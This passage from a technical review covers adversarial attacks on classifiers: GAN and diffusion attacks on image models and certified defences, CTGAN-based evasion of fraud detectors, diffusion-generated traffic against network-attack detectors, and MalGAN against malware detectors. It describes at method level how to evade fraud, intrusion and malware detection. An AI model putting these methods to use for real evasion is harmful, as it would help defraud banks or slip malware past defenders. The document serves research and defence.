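The term L₀ = −log f(y_wrong | g(z, y_true)) falls as the target f becomes more confident in the wrong label. L₁ penalises the search for moving far from a random starting point, because it might otherwise arrive at the same image every time. L₂ falls as a separate classifier, trained together with the GAN, becomes more confident that the image shows the intended class. L₂ helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assume is largely the case. The smooth-generator bound of Fawzi and colleagues gives one reason to expect such a search to find images that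 fool the target.

Generating an image without an original does not guarantee its true class, so Song and colleagues had people label every image. Five online workers each chose a class for the image or marked it as illegitimate, and the majority vote counted as the true label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the known label 99.6% of the time.

Certified defences come with a proof that no change to a given image within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. For two such defences on MNIST, the proofs guaranteed that attacks limited to 0.1 per pixel could succeed on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 misclassified images of each digit and counted only those in which the workers saw the intended digit. By that measure, the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time against one defence and 88.8% against the other. For the digit 1, only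 48.3% and 57.3% of the images passed the human check.

None of this contradicts the proofs, which cover only images within 0.1 of an image in the data set. A newly drawn digit is almost never that close to one. Even shifting a digit sideways by one pixel, which leaves it the same digit, can change the pixels at the edge of a stroke by nearly 1, almost ten times the limit. A defender could compute a certificate for the new image, but it would only prove that the classifier gives the same wrong answer for nearby images. Song and colleagues therefore say that they did not break the defences, because they attacked under different rules.

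An attacker could also make larger changes to existing digits. With the limit raised to 0.31 for one defence and 0.2 for the other, an ordinary attack succeeded about as often as the generated digits, but the changes were easy to see. Workers asked to pick out the artificial image from a pair were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time for the altered digits, and 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the generated ones. The generated digits were more convincing, but workers still identified them much more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

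The attack also worked against adversarially trained classifiers. Its success rate, again measured by human labels, was 85.2% on the MNIST challenge model, compared with 10.4% for the best published attack within the contest's limit. The rate was 84.2% for a classifier of house-number photographs and 91.1% for one that sorted faces into male and female. Song and colleagues chose these tasks because people find them easy, and avoided CIFAR-10 because its labels are more ambiguous.

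However, the generated images were largely specific to the model they targeted. Song and colleagues took the digits that had deceived the challenge model and passed the human check, and gave them to a network of the same design without adversarial training, which classified 95.1% of them correctly. A defender could have caught most of these images by comparing the two models' outputs, at least until the attacker searched for images that deceived both.

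*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, also from 2018, attacked the same challenge model without a separate search for each image. It added the target's loss to the training of a conditional GAN, so that the generator learned to produce misclassified digits. The added loss counted only images that had not yet received the wrong label. Without this restriction, 1s and 7s meant to be misclassified as 2s grew extra marks at the top and bottom and began to look like 2s. Unrestricted attacks in general carry this risk, because the surest way for a generator to get an image labelled as a given digit is to draw that digit.

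The reported success rate on the challenge model was 64.2%, with no limit on how much an image could be changed. The study left readers to judge from printed samples whether the digits were recognisable, so some of the 64.2% may be unreadable digits or digits that the classifier read correctly. According to the study, some of its CIFAR-10 images are also unconvincing. Song and colleagues' 85.2% on the same model is better evidence because people had labelled the images it was based on.

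### Guiding a diffusion model towards a wrong label

Diffusion models produce better images than these early GANs, and since 2023 attackers have been able to use ready-made ones. The user names a class, and each denoising step moves the image towards that class. An attacker adds a second adjustment at each step, computed from the target model.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, write the push as

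x̃ = x̄ + σ²·s·∇log p(y_wrong | x̄)

Here x̄ is the partly denoised image after an ordinary step towards the true class, and p is the probability that the target model assigns to the wrong label, which the push raises. The strength of the push is set by s, and σ² is the variance of the noise that the diffusion model adds at that step, so the pushes shrink as the image becomes clearer. The next denoising step starts from x̃ and tends to remove whatever looks unnatural, leaving mainly changes that fit a plausible picture. After the last step, Huang and Tang adjust the starting noise with the target's gradient and run the process again, three times in all.

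Other attacks use variations of this method. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues, introduced a guidance term of this kind into the denoising steps. *VENOM* (2025) averages the gradient over successive steps to smooth the changes. *TRAIL* (2025) adds some noise to an existing image, then reconstructs it under guidance with a diffusion model adapted to the attack.

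Huang and Tang tested their attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With access to the target's gradients and no limit on pixel changes, it succeeded between 88.7% and 100% of the time on four networks. When they submitted the same images to other models, the average success rate was between 49.8% and 57.3%, depending on which network supplied the gradients. PGD, which makes only small changes, averaged between 18.9% and 25.0%. Two adversarially trained models misclassified 57.6% and 48.1% of the diffusion images.

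The success rates use the class that the diffusion model was asked to draw as each image's true class. Huang and Tang assessed the images with automatic measures such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID means a closer match. FID does not measure whether a particular image still belongs to its intended class, so a set of sharp photographs of the wrong animals could score well.

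### When guidance only makes small changes

Attacks with no limit on perturbation size may still make only small changes. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) compared images that a diffusion model produced with and without AdvDiff-style guidance and found them almost identical. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls towards natural images while the target's gradient pushes towards the nearest image that the target mislabels, which usually differs imperceptibly. The result is an ordinary small perturbation of a generated image instead of a real one.

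To get larger changes, they average the target's answers over transformed copies of the image, such as rotated and cropped ones, because small perturbations often stop working after such transformations. They also change what the diffusion model is asked to draw. If a tiger is to pass as toilet paper, part of the guidance comes from a prompt that names only the tiger and part from a prompt that names both. The noise that the model removes at each step becomes

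ε + (1 − μ)·ω·v_true + μ·ρ·v_both

where ε is the model's prediction without a prompt, and v_true and v_both are the differences that the two prompts make to it. The weights ω and ρ set the strength of each prompt, and μ moves the image from the true class towards the mixture. Collins and colleagues used μ = 0.2 and kept the push from the target model as well.

The strongest version of the attack used gradients from ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. It fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time and eight other models between 45.3% and 72.1% of the time. Two of the eight had undergone adversarial training, and they misclassified 65.3% and 66.8% of the images. Plain guidance with the same gradients fooled the eight models between 29.7% and 44.3% of the time. These models misclassify at most 10.9% of ordinary test photographs, but some of them might misclassify more of a diffusion model's images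 even without an attack, so the guidance may not have caused all of the errors.

Collins and colleagues also asked 22 participants what the images showed. Each looked at 60 images, and overall they saw the true class in 91% of cases, the attacker's class in 7% and neither in 2%. Correcting for this hardly changes the result for ResNet-50, but could substantially change it for ViT-H, the most resistant model. If 9% of all images had lost their true class and ViT-H's "errors" included every one of them, the attack's success rate would fall from 45.3% to about 36%.

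The study covered only 148 easily recognisable classes, because untrained people often cannot tell apart fine-grained classes such as dog breeds. The strongest version of the attack uses the class closest in meaning to the true one as its wrong label, which Collins and colleagues note can result in a mix-up between two similar breeds. The study probably leaves out many such cases. Collins and colleagues also found that higher values of μ sometimes produced images that actually showed the attacker's class.

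The attack is slow, taking 103 seconds per image compared with 0.3 for PGD. A thousand images would take more than a day on the single graphics card that Collins and colleagues used. The attack lacks the speed that made AdvGAN attractive, although it doesn't require the attacker to train a generator.

### Querying the target during denoising

Gradient guidance requires either access to the target model's internals or a substitute model. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used queries instead of the gradient. They took a real photograph, worked backwards through the last five of a diffusion model's 20 steps to a noisy version, and then denoised it. Before the first step and after each one, they queried the target model and altered the latent code, the compressed form in which the diffusion model stores the image.

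In their most effective version, they estimate the gradient as

ĝ = (1/q)·Σ [S(x + ηu) − S(x)]/η · u

S is the logarithm of the target's probability for the most likely wrong label, and the sum runs over q random directions u. Each direction has a positive weight if it raises S and a negative weight if it lowers S, so the sum points roughly along the gradient. Like FGSM, the attack then uses only the sign of each component. Each round of queries can change a latent number by at most 0.1, but the attack sets no limit on the final pixels.

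Chen and colleagues tested their attack on eleven ImageNet classifiers and reported the accuracy that remained, as in the MNIST challenge. Average accuracy fell from 89.4% to 12.1% with up to 720 queries per image. The best attack that relied on substitute models reduced accuracy to 17.7% and produced less natural images, with an FID of 72.0 compared with 59.6 for their attack.

Adding guidance towards the target's second-ranked class lowered the average accuracy further, to 6.1%, but raised the FID to 67.4. In a separate test with half as many queries per step, most of the drop in accuracy came from the search that queries the target. Guidance alone had almost no effect, leaving ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy, while the query-based search alone reduced it to 20.8% and the two together reduced it to 14.2%.

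The query-based search reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained models from 83.2% to 9.6%, and adding guidance reduced it further to 5.5%. Unlike the attacker in the AdvGAN tests, the attacker here searched each defended model directly for weaknesses. The comparison is still not a fair test of adversarial training, which usually aims to protect against small pixel changes.

The attack depends on the target's probabilities. An attack that used only the final label reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 45.2% after 7,200 queries, while the probability-based attack reduced it to 10.3% after 720. Many of the images from the label-only attack were so close to the boundary between two classes that saving them as ordinary 8-bit files restored the correct label.

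Chen and colleagues treat the class of the original photograph as the true class and assess the results with FID and sample images. They warn that guidance towards a competing class can change the meaning of an image. The guided version produced the lowest accuracies, 5.5% and 6.1%, so a human check would matter most for those figures.

### Chest X-rays and the reading of clinicians

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked a chest X-ray classifier in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. They kept the diffusion model and the classifier fixed and trained only the part that turns a text prompt into numbers. The prompt contains an invented word, and training adjusts the numbers until the classifier mislabels the reconstructed X-ray. The wrong label therefore influences the denoising through the prompt, without a separate adjustment at each step. Among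 the images that succeed, the attack keeps the one closest to the original, although similarity scores can be misleading for medical images.

For a single disease, partial lung collapse, the attack reduced the area under the ROC curve to between 0.39 and 0.56, depending on the classifier. This measure is the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For classifiers that detect many diseases at once, the attack reduced the area to between 0.44 and 0.49.

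Clinicians then examined the altered X-rays. Their reading was unchanged for 95.9% of the single-disease images, but for only 73.8% of those with several possible diseases. In the remaining cases, the attack had changed what the clinician saw as well as what the classifier reported. Pal and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.908 between the altered images and the originals (1 means identical), but they argue that no such score can establish that the diagnosis is unchanged.

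## Experiments with tabular data and conditional tabular GANs

Fraud and intrusion detectors mostly take rows of tabular data as input. An attack generator therefore has to produce believable rows, and researchers need a way to establish their true class without relying on inspection. Clinicians could look at an altered X-ray and judge whether the diagnosis had changed, but they could not check a row of bank data this way, because a fraudulent application and an honest one can contain exactly the same values.

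### Why tables are hard for a GAN

Unlike an image, whose pixels are all numbers on the same scale, a table mixes numeric columns, such as income, with categorical ones, such as employment status. In *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, Xu, Skoularidou and colleagues (2019) found problems in modelling both kinds of column and designed CTGAN to solve them.

The values in a numeric column often cluster around several peaks, called modes. In the eight real data sets that Xu and colleagues used, 57 of 123 numeric columns had more than one mode. The number of recent applications from the same postcode, for instance, could cluster around one value in small towns and a higher one in cities. An ordinary GAN tends to reproduce one cluster and miss the other. The usual scaling maps the lowest value in a column to −1 and the highest to 1. This makes the problem worse when a few extreme values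 squeeze all the others into a narrow band.

Real rows encode a category as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of that category and 0 everywhere else. A generator outputs probabilities, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a discriminator can identify them as fake just because they are not exact zeros and ones. A generator can also leave out rare categories. If 1% of applications are fraudulent, a generator that never produces a fraudulent one changes the distribution so little that the discriminator can barely detect the difference.

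### How CTGAN encodes a row

For example, an invented application could have three columns, which record that 1,700 recent applications have come from the same postcode, that the applicant is self-employed, and that the application is fraudulent.

CTGAN begins with mode-specific normalisation. It fits a mixture of normal distributions to each column of numbers, with a mean η, a standard deviation φ and a weight for each mode. Suppose the postcode column has a town mode with mean 1,000, standard deviation 250 and weight 0.7, and a city mode with mean 3,000, standard deviation 500 and weight 0.3. The value 1,700 could belong to either. Multiplying each mode's weight by its density at 1,700 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the town mode, or a probability of 73%. CTGAN draws one of the modes with these probabilities and computes the value's position within it:

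α = (c − η) / (4φ)

If CTGAN draws the town mode, α = (1,700 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.70. If it draws the city mode, α = (1,700 − 3,000) / 2,000 = −0.65. Dividing by four standard deviations keeps nearly every value between −1 and 1, the range the generator can output. A one-hot vector β records which mode it drew.

The other two columns become ordinary one-hot vectors. With three employment categories (employed, self-employed, unemployed) and two values for the label (honest, fraud), the whole row is

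(0.70, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1)

The first three numbers are α and β, the next three give the employment status, and the last two give the label. Decoding reverses the calculation, giving 1,000 + 0.70 × 1,000 = 1,700. The generator produces its categories with the Gumbel softmax, a function that makes the output close to one-hot but still allows gradients to pass through, which avoids the problem with exact zeros and ones.

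Xu and colleagues measured the quality of the synthetic rows by training classifiers on them and testing those classifiers on real rows. When they replaced mode-specific normalisation with scaling to the range −1 to 1, the classifiers' performance fell by 25.7 percentage points.

### The conditional vector, training by sampling and the critic

To make the generator learn rare categories, CTGAN gives it a conditional vector along with the noise. This vector has one position for every category in every categorical column, and a single 1 marks the category that the new row should have. In the example, the vector for fraud is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). To penalise rows that don't match the specified category, the generator's loss includes the cross-entropy between that category and the one it produces. If the generator gives "fraud" a probability of 0.2, this adds −log 0.2 = 1.61 to the loss, compared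 with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

CTGAN uses training by sampling to choose which category to generate. It picks a categorical column at random, then picks a category from that column with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's frequency. The bank-account data that Jesus and colleagues released contain 11,029 fraudulent applications and 988,971 legitimate ones. Picking the label by plain frequency would select fraud 1.1% of the time. The logarithms are 9.3 and 13.8, so CTGAN selects fraud about 40% of the time when it picks the label. It also draws real rows from the selected category, so that generated frauds are compared with real frauds. Without this sampling, the performance of classifiers trained on the synthetic rows fell by 17.8 points, and without the conditional vector as well, it fell by 36.5.

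In place of a discriminator that outputs a probability, CTGAN has a critic C that gives each row an unrestricted score. The critic learns to minimise

E[C(generated)] − E[C(real)] + 10·E[(‖∇C‖ − 1)²]

The first two terms reward the critic for scoring real rows higher than generated ones. The last term, the gradient penalty, keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at points between real and generated rows. With this limit on the slope, the gap between the average scores approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated data would have to move to match the real data. This distance gives the generator a useful gradient even when its rows are easy to distinguish from real ones. *Hierarchical Conditional Tabular GAN for Multi-Tabular Synthetic Data Generation* (2024), which extends CTGAN to databases with several linked tables, describes the same loss. The critic also takes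 rows in packs of ten, which makes it easier to detect when the generator keeps producing the same row.

An attacker has to adapt CTGAN, like any GAN, to use it in an attack, either by choosing the rows it trains on or by adding the target model to its loss. Researchers tried each approach in 2024, with very different results.

### Imitating the mistakes of three fraud detectors

Lunga and Sreehari (2024), in *Undermining Image and Text Classification Algorithms Using Adversarial Attacks*, attacked fraud detectors, which they call text classifiers. They drew a sample with about as many fraudulent as honest applications from the bank-account data of Jesus and colleagues, and replaced each category with a whole number. They trained a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost (the last two combine many trees) on 80% of the rows and tested them on the rest.

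They then collected the test rows that all three classifiers had misjudged, 139 frauds and 14 honest applications. They reasoned that such rows lie near the decision boundary, so similar rows should also cause errors. Collecting them requires only the classifiers' final answers and the true labels. A real fraudster would have some of this information, because they know which of their own applications the bank accepted.

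Lunga and Sreehari produced similar rows in two ways. They trained CTGAN on the 153 seed rows for 100 epochs. They also used SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed for data in which one class is rare. SMOTE has no neural network and needs no training. As *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes it, the method takes a row xᵢ from the rare class, picks one of that row's nearest neighbours xⱼ in the same class, and places a new row at a random point on the line between them:

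x_new = xᵢ + λ·(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two rows are (0.6, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.3) and λ is 0.25, the new row is (0.65, 0.45).

Between the original test set and the attacked one, the three classifiers' accuracy fell from 91.2% to 68.8%, from 94.2% to 62.1% and from 94.1% to 65.9%. In a separate experiment on images, Lunga and Sreehari used gradients to alter the parts of a face that most influenced a recognition network, and its accuracy fell from 98.75% to 68%.

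### Which errors increased

A fall in accuracy does not show whether the detectors missed more fraud or raised more false alarms. The published error counts are easy to misread because the "positive" class is evidently honest applications, so a missed fraud counts as a false positive. Before the attack, the random forest had only 31 false negatives, but it missed 139 frauds that the other two classifiers also missed, so those false negatives cannot be the missed frauds. With honest applications as the positive class, it missed 191 frauds, which is consistent with the 139 missed by all three.

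The reported recall supports this reading. The random forest's recall after the attack is 0.45, which matches 1,177 true negatives out of 2,609 actual negatives, whereas the usual formula would give 0.94 from the same counts. With fraud as the negative class, the detectors missed roughly half of the frauds, but a reader who took "positive" to mean fraud would conclude from the counts that they still caught about nine in ten.

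| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 91.2% → 68.8% | 94.2% → 62.1% | 94.1% → 65.9% |
| Frauds caught, before → after | 91.7% → 58.8% | 90.4% → 45.1% | 92.2% → 52.9% |
| Honest applications passed, before → after | 90.7% → 87.4% | 98.5% → 94.2% | 96.9% → 90.6% |

The last two rows of the table come from the counts. For the random forest and XGBoost, the counts before the attack also imply slightly higher accuracies than the reported ones, 94.5% and 94.6%.

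The mix of classes also changed, from about half frauds in the original 4,000 test rows to 65% frauds in the 3,994 rows of the attacked set. This lowered the accuracy further because the classifiers now did worse on frauds. With equal numbers of each class, the same detection rates would give accuracies of 73%, 70% and 72%, so the changed mix accounts for about a fifth of the fall in accuracy.

### What the attacked set contains

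Lunga and Sreehari do not explain how they assembled those 3,994 rows. They cannot have added generated rows to the whole original test set, because it had 2,008 honest applications and the attacked set has only 1,385. The attacked set might consist entirely of generated rows, in which case the random forest misclassified 38% of them. Or about one-third of the rows might be generated, with the random forest misclassifying all of them and classifying the remaining ordinary rows as well as before. Both would produce an accuracy of about 62%, so readers cannot calculate an attack success rate from that figure.

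SMOTE's contribution is clearer, and it is not what a fraudster would want. Lunga and Sreehari used SMOTE to increase the smaller class, honest applications, from 14 rows to 139. The 125 added rows were therefore honest applications that resembled false alarms, so any new frauds must have come from CTGAN.

CTGAN had only 153 seed rows to learn from. Its batch size of 500 was more than three times that number, so every batch had to repeat rows. Even much larger tables can still be too small for CTGAN. In *A Framework for Generating Realistic Synthetic Tabular Data*, Petrakos, Moodie and Savy (2025) compared it with vine copulas, a classical statistical method that models how pairs of columns depend on each other. As part of a procedure that generated the columns in order, the copulas reproduced data from a trial with 2,139 patients better than CTGAN did. The rows that CTGAN generated from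 the seeds may have been poor imitations, which classifiers can misjudge simply because their labels do not fit their features.

### Errors by construction

All three classifiers misclassified every seed row before the attack began, so a generator that copied the seeds perfectly would produce rows with an error rate of 100% without discovering anything new. Lunga and Sreehari also tested the generated rows on the classifiers used to select the seeds, so the experiment does not show whether the rows would fool a fourth classifier. Training CTGAN on 153 randomly chosen test rows would have been a useful control. If accuracy had fallen almost as much on that generator's output, the cause would have been the generator's quality rather than the choice of seeds.

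The more serious problem is that a generated row's label may not be its most probable class. Suppose 5% of the applications with a certain combination of values are frauds and the rest are honest. The best possible detector passes them all, including the frauds. An attacker who collects the missed frauds and trains CTGAN on them will get more rows with the same combination of values, nearly all labelled "fraud". The detector will pass these too, so its accuracy on them will be close to zero, even though it is making the best decision the data allow. These rows would not count as adversarial examples under the definition of Stutz and colleagues, which requires the original class to remain the most probable one.

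The study did not test how many of the seeds were of this kind. The labels also do not correspond to real fraudsters. The bank-account data are themselves synthetic, so Lunga and Sreehari trained CTGAN on rows that CTGAN had generated, and both times it generated the "fraud" label like any other column.

Other researchers have produced the mismatch between label and features on purpose. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, describes an attack in which Parfenov and colleagues gave a conditional GAN false class labels during training. The resulting rows resemble real data of one class but carry the label of the other. Whether such a row represents an evasion or a labelling error depends on whether someone could commit the fraud it describes.

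### Rules that a record must obey

Each row must also describe a fraud that is possible. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues distinguish three kinds of domain constraint. Some features, such as a date of birth, cannot change. Others have a fixed form, so an age must be a whole number in a plausible range. Features can also depend on each other, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt.

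Limiting the size of the change works well for images, but it does not enforce any of these rules or ensure that the true class stays the same. For example, changing an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, but the bank may then be right to refuse the loan.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), gradient attacks on models that assess loan applicants were much weaker when they could alter only six features that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, including annual income, loan purpose and postcode.

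Lunga and Sreehari did not check their rows against any constraints. SMOTE automatically preserves any linear constraint that both parent rows satisfy. For example, if the average transaction is no larger than the maximum in both parents, the same is true of every point on the line between them. SMOTE does not preserve categories in this way. If the parents are applications with payment types 1 and 4, the row halfway between them has payment type 2.5. Rounding gives a valid code, but one that neither parent had.

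### Four generators with a repair layer

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, took the other approach and added the target model to the loss. They adapted four tabular generators to take an existing record as input instead of noise and return an altered version. The four were CTGAN, TableGAN, a variational autoencoder called TVAE, and a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), the older and simpler design from which CTGAN takes its critic. The loss had the same three-part structure as AdvGAN's.

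To enforce the constraints, Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues attached a repair layer to the generator's output. It takes rules written as linear inequalities,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0

and checks the record against each of them. If the record violates a rule, the layer changes it as little as possible until it complies. Suppose the generator outputs an average transaction of 120 and a maximum of 100. The rule is maximum − average ≥ 0, and the record gives −20. The outcome depends on the order in which the layer handles the features. If the average comes first, the layer keeps it and raises the maximum to 120. If the maximum comes first, the layer lowers the average to 100. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues used a random order, and extended the layer to handle if–then rules.

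The layer is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it during training and the generator can learn how the repair will change its output. An attacker can also leave the layer out of training and apply it only to the finished records.

The experiments covered three neural networks and four data sets: web addresses that might be phishing sites (URL), intensive-care patients (WiDS), applicants for home-equity credit (HELOC) and faulty steel plates (FSP). An attack succeeded if the record changed the target's prediction, satisfied all constraints and stayed within the distance limit. The table gives success rates against one of the networks, TabTransformer, and that network's error rate on ordinary records. "Repaired" means the layer was part of the training.

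| | URL | WiDS | HELOC | FSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | 9% | 22% | 28% | 35% |
| CTGAN | 7% | 3% | 18% | 7% |
| CTGAN, repaired | 7% | 20% | 32% | 46% |
| WGAN | 59% | 4% | 33% | 25% |
| WGAN, repaired | 60% | 18% | 95% | 54% |
| MOEVA (genetic search) | 85% | 64% | 100% | 74% |

Without the repair layer, CTGAN's success rate did not exceed the target's ordinary error rate in any of the twelve combinations of network and data set. With the layer included in training, it exceeded that rate in five combinations, by at most 11 percentage points. With the layer added only after training, it exceeded the rate in one combination and exactly equalled it in five others. CTGAN may have had no effect in those five, because an attack that changed nothing would also match the ordinary error rate if records that the target already misjudged count as successes.

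Only the WGAN version raised the error rate substantially. It reached 95% against TabTransformer on the credit data, compared with 33% without the repair layer. Across all four generators, training with the layer increased the success rate in 37 of 48 cases, because invalid records count as failures and the layer makes them valid. On the patient data, none of the generators exceeded the ordinary error rate.

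MOEVA, a genetic attack designed for constrained data, was best or joint best in nine of the twelve combinations. The generators' advantage is speed. The repaired WGAN took 2 to 25 minutes to train and then generated its records in less than a fifth of a second.

The paper gives the distance limit as ε = 0.05 in the text but ε = 0.5 in the caption above the results. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, the larger limit allows a single feature to change by half its range, and the smaller one by only a twentieth. The ranking of the attacks should hold if they were all tested under the same limit, but we cannot tell whether the 95% refers to small changes or large ones.

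### New rows and altered records

CTGAN seemed to work well for Lunga and Sreehari and badly for Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, but the two studies gave it different tasks. Lunga and Sreehari used it to produce synthetic evasion data. The new rows did not have to stay close to an existing record or satisfy any constraints. CTGAN only had to imitate its training data, which is what Xu and colleagues designed it to do. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues needed it to change the target model's output while barely altering a given record. They also removed CTGAN's conditional loss, so their version lacked part of what makes it good at rare categories.

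GANs are generally poor at reproducing a particular record. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compares a GAN and a variational autoencoder trained to reconstruct rows of census data. The autoencoder got 98.6% of the categories right and the GAN 11.6%. An autoencoder's loss penalises every difference from the original row, whereas a GAN is trained only to produce plausible rows.

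A single wrong category is enough to make an alteration fail, because changing a yes-or-no feature moves it a distance of 1, which exceeds both of the limits in Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues' paper. This may have hurt CTGAN in particular, since it samples its categories, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because TVAE is an autoencoder and did no better. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues call the success of the older WGAN surprising and do not explain it.

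The studies also used different baselines. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues compared each success rate with the errors the target makes anyway. Lunga and Sreehari's result is hard to interpret by that standard, because their method starts from errors the target has already made. Their experiment suggests that CTGAN can generate more frauds that a detector misses, provided the labels are right, but it gives no reason to think that CTGAN can turn a fraud the detector catches into one it misses.

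The 2025 review classes 14 attacks as learning-based, 12 of which use GANs. It concludes that most GAN attacks perform worse than the best gradient and search methods, but it bases this on a single direct comparison, the 2024 study by Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues. The two papers have two authors in common.

### Altering records through an autoencoder

He and colleagues built their own attack on the autoencoder. The attacker adds a change δ to a record's latent code z, and the autoencoder rebuilds a record from z + δ. The attack searches for the δ that minimises

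λ·max(s_true − s_other, 0) + ‖δ‖²

where s_true is the target model's score for the correct class and s_other its highest score for any other class. The first term disappears once the target gives the wrong answer, and the second keeps the latent change small. Because categories and numbers share one continuous latent space, the attacker can follow gradients even for columns such as employment status.

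He and colleagues compared the autoencoder attack with FGSM on six data sets and measured how many of the altered records were outliers, meaning statistically unlike the training data. On data about phishing websites, FGSM fooled one neural network 94.6% of the time, but every altered record was an outlier. The autoencoder attack succeeded 98.0% of the time, with 17.8% outliers. On the census data, it succeeded only 51.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for FGSM, but its outlier rate was 16.5%, compared with 78.2%. After subtracting outliers, the autoencoder attack did better than FGSM on both data sets.

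The attack needs enough data. On a German credit data set with 1,000 records, the autoencoder reconstructed only 74% of the categories correctly, and the attack succeeded at most 13.4% of the time, while FGSM always succeeded at least 90% of the time. An attacker with a few hundred stolen records would probably do better with simpler methods.

The outlier rates somewhat favour this attack because He and colleagues measured them in the latent space of the same autoencoder that produced the records. Their formula also compares a distance with a threshold meant for the square of that distance. For a latent space with 16 dimensions, the threshold is 26.3 but should be about 5.1. If they used the formula as written, many records that passed as normal would fail a correct test. Their evaluation measures statistical similarity but does not test domain constraints or the true class.

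### Diffusion and language models for tables

Diffusion models can also generate tables as well as images. In *Diff-DDoS*, Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) used one called TabDDPM to test detectors of attacks on mobile networks. The detectors take the volume of text messages, calls and internet traffic in 81 cells of Milan's network over ten minutes, and classify each cell as under attack or not. Hussain and colleagues first trained them on crude artificial attacks that, for example, multiplied the number of text messages by 169.5 or the internet traffic by 43.3. The detectors recognised such attacks almost perfectly.

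For the test, TabDDPM learned from normal traffic only and generated new records. Hussain and colleagues then changed these moderately, for example by multiplying text messages by 2 to 5 or cutting calls to 30–70% of their original level. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of attacked cells that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. For ResNet50, the larger of two networks, F1 fell from nearly 100% to 0 in three of the four scenarios and to 7.6% in the fourth, in which the attack suppressed calls. The smaller network's F1 also fell to 0 in three scenarios but was 52.6% in the fourth.

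Much of the larger network's failure was due to its threshold of 0.5. It still ranked attacked cells above normal ones most of the time, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.90 and 0.99, but its scores for attacked cells had dropped below the threshold. A defender with examples of the new attacks could have lowered it. The smaller network's problem was not only its threshold, since its area of 0.43 for text-message attacks was worse than guessing.

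Hussain and colleagues generated these records without feedback from the detectors, so the experiment tests how well the detectors generalise from crude attacks to milder ones, not how they cope with an attacker who adapts. The labels are also uncertain. A cell counts as attacked if it contains a generated record, but in the call scenario these records were only 0.59 standard deviations from normal traffic, and a real cell could easily have that few calls on a quiet day.

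The survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) lists attack generation among the uses of diffusion models in its field. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) contains the necessary mechanism but uses it for another purpose. It guides each denoising step with a classifier's gradient until the predicted class of a network record changes, much as image attacks do. The result is a counterfactual explanation, which shows an analyst which changes to the record would have changed the classifier's decision. The altered record may describe harmless traffic. An attacker would need the prediction to change while the intrusion still worked, which the guidance alone does not ensure.

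Language models can also generate table rows from a few examples in a prompt. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) used such models to expand 80 real records into 5,000 synthetic ones, and studied an attacker who tampers with some of the examples. In one test, the attacker changed the examples for African-American defendants to have chosen values, such as few prior offences, and the synthetic records for that group shifted towards those values. This is a poisoning attack rather than an evasion attack, because it harms a classifier only if someone trains it on the synthetic records.

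## Experiments with malware and intrusion detectors

Unlike with bank data, researchers can test whether altered malware has kept its true class by running it to see whether it still does its damage. MalGAN and IDSGAN, the two best-known GAN attacks in this field, were not tested this way because they altered only the numbers that a detector reads. Researchers have since examined whether anyone could build the programs or send the traffic that such numbers describe.

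### MalGAN

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, designed MalGAN to attack malware detectors whose internals the attacker cannot see. Their detectors read 160 binary features, each set to 1 if the program calls a particular operating-system function, such as writing to a file, and 0 if it does not.

The generator takes a malware sample's vector m and some random noise, which lets it produce different versions of the same sample. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each function, and rounding turns these numbers into a binary vector o'. The altered vector is

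m' = m OR o'

with a 1 wherever either vector has one. The generator can therefore add function calls but never remove them. Hu and Tan chose this rule because malware that can no longer write files, for example, may stop working.

Suppose there are only four functions and the malware calls the first and the last, so m = (1, 0, 0, 1). If the generator outputs (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7), rounding gives o' = (0, 1, 0, 1), and the altered vector is (1, 1, 0, 1), which adds a call to the second function. Rounding would block the gradients during training, so MalGAN trains on the larger of m and the unrounded output at each position, here (1, 0.9, 0.3, 1).

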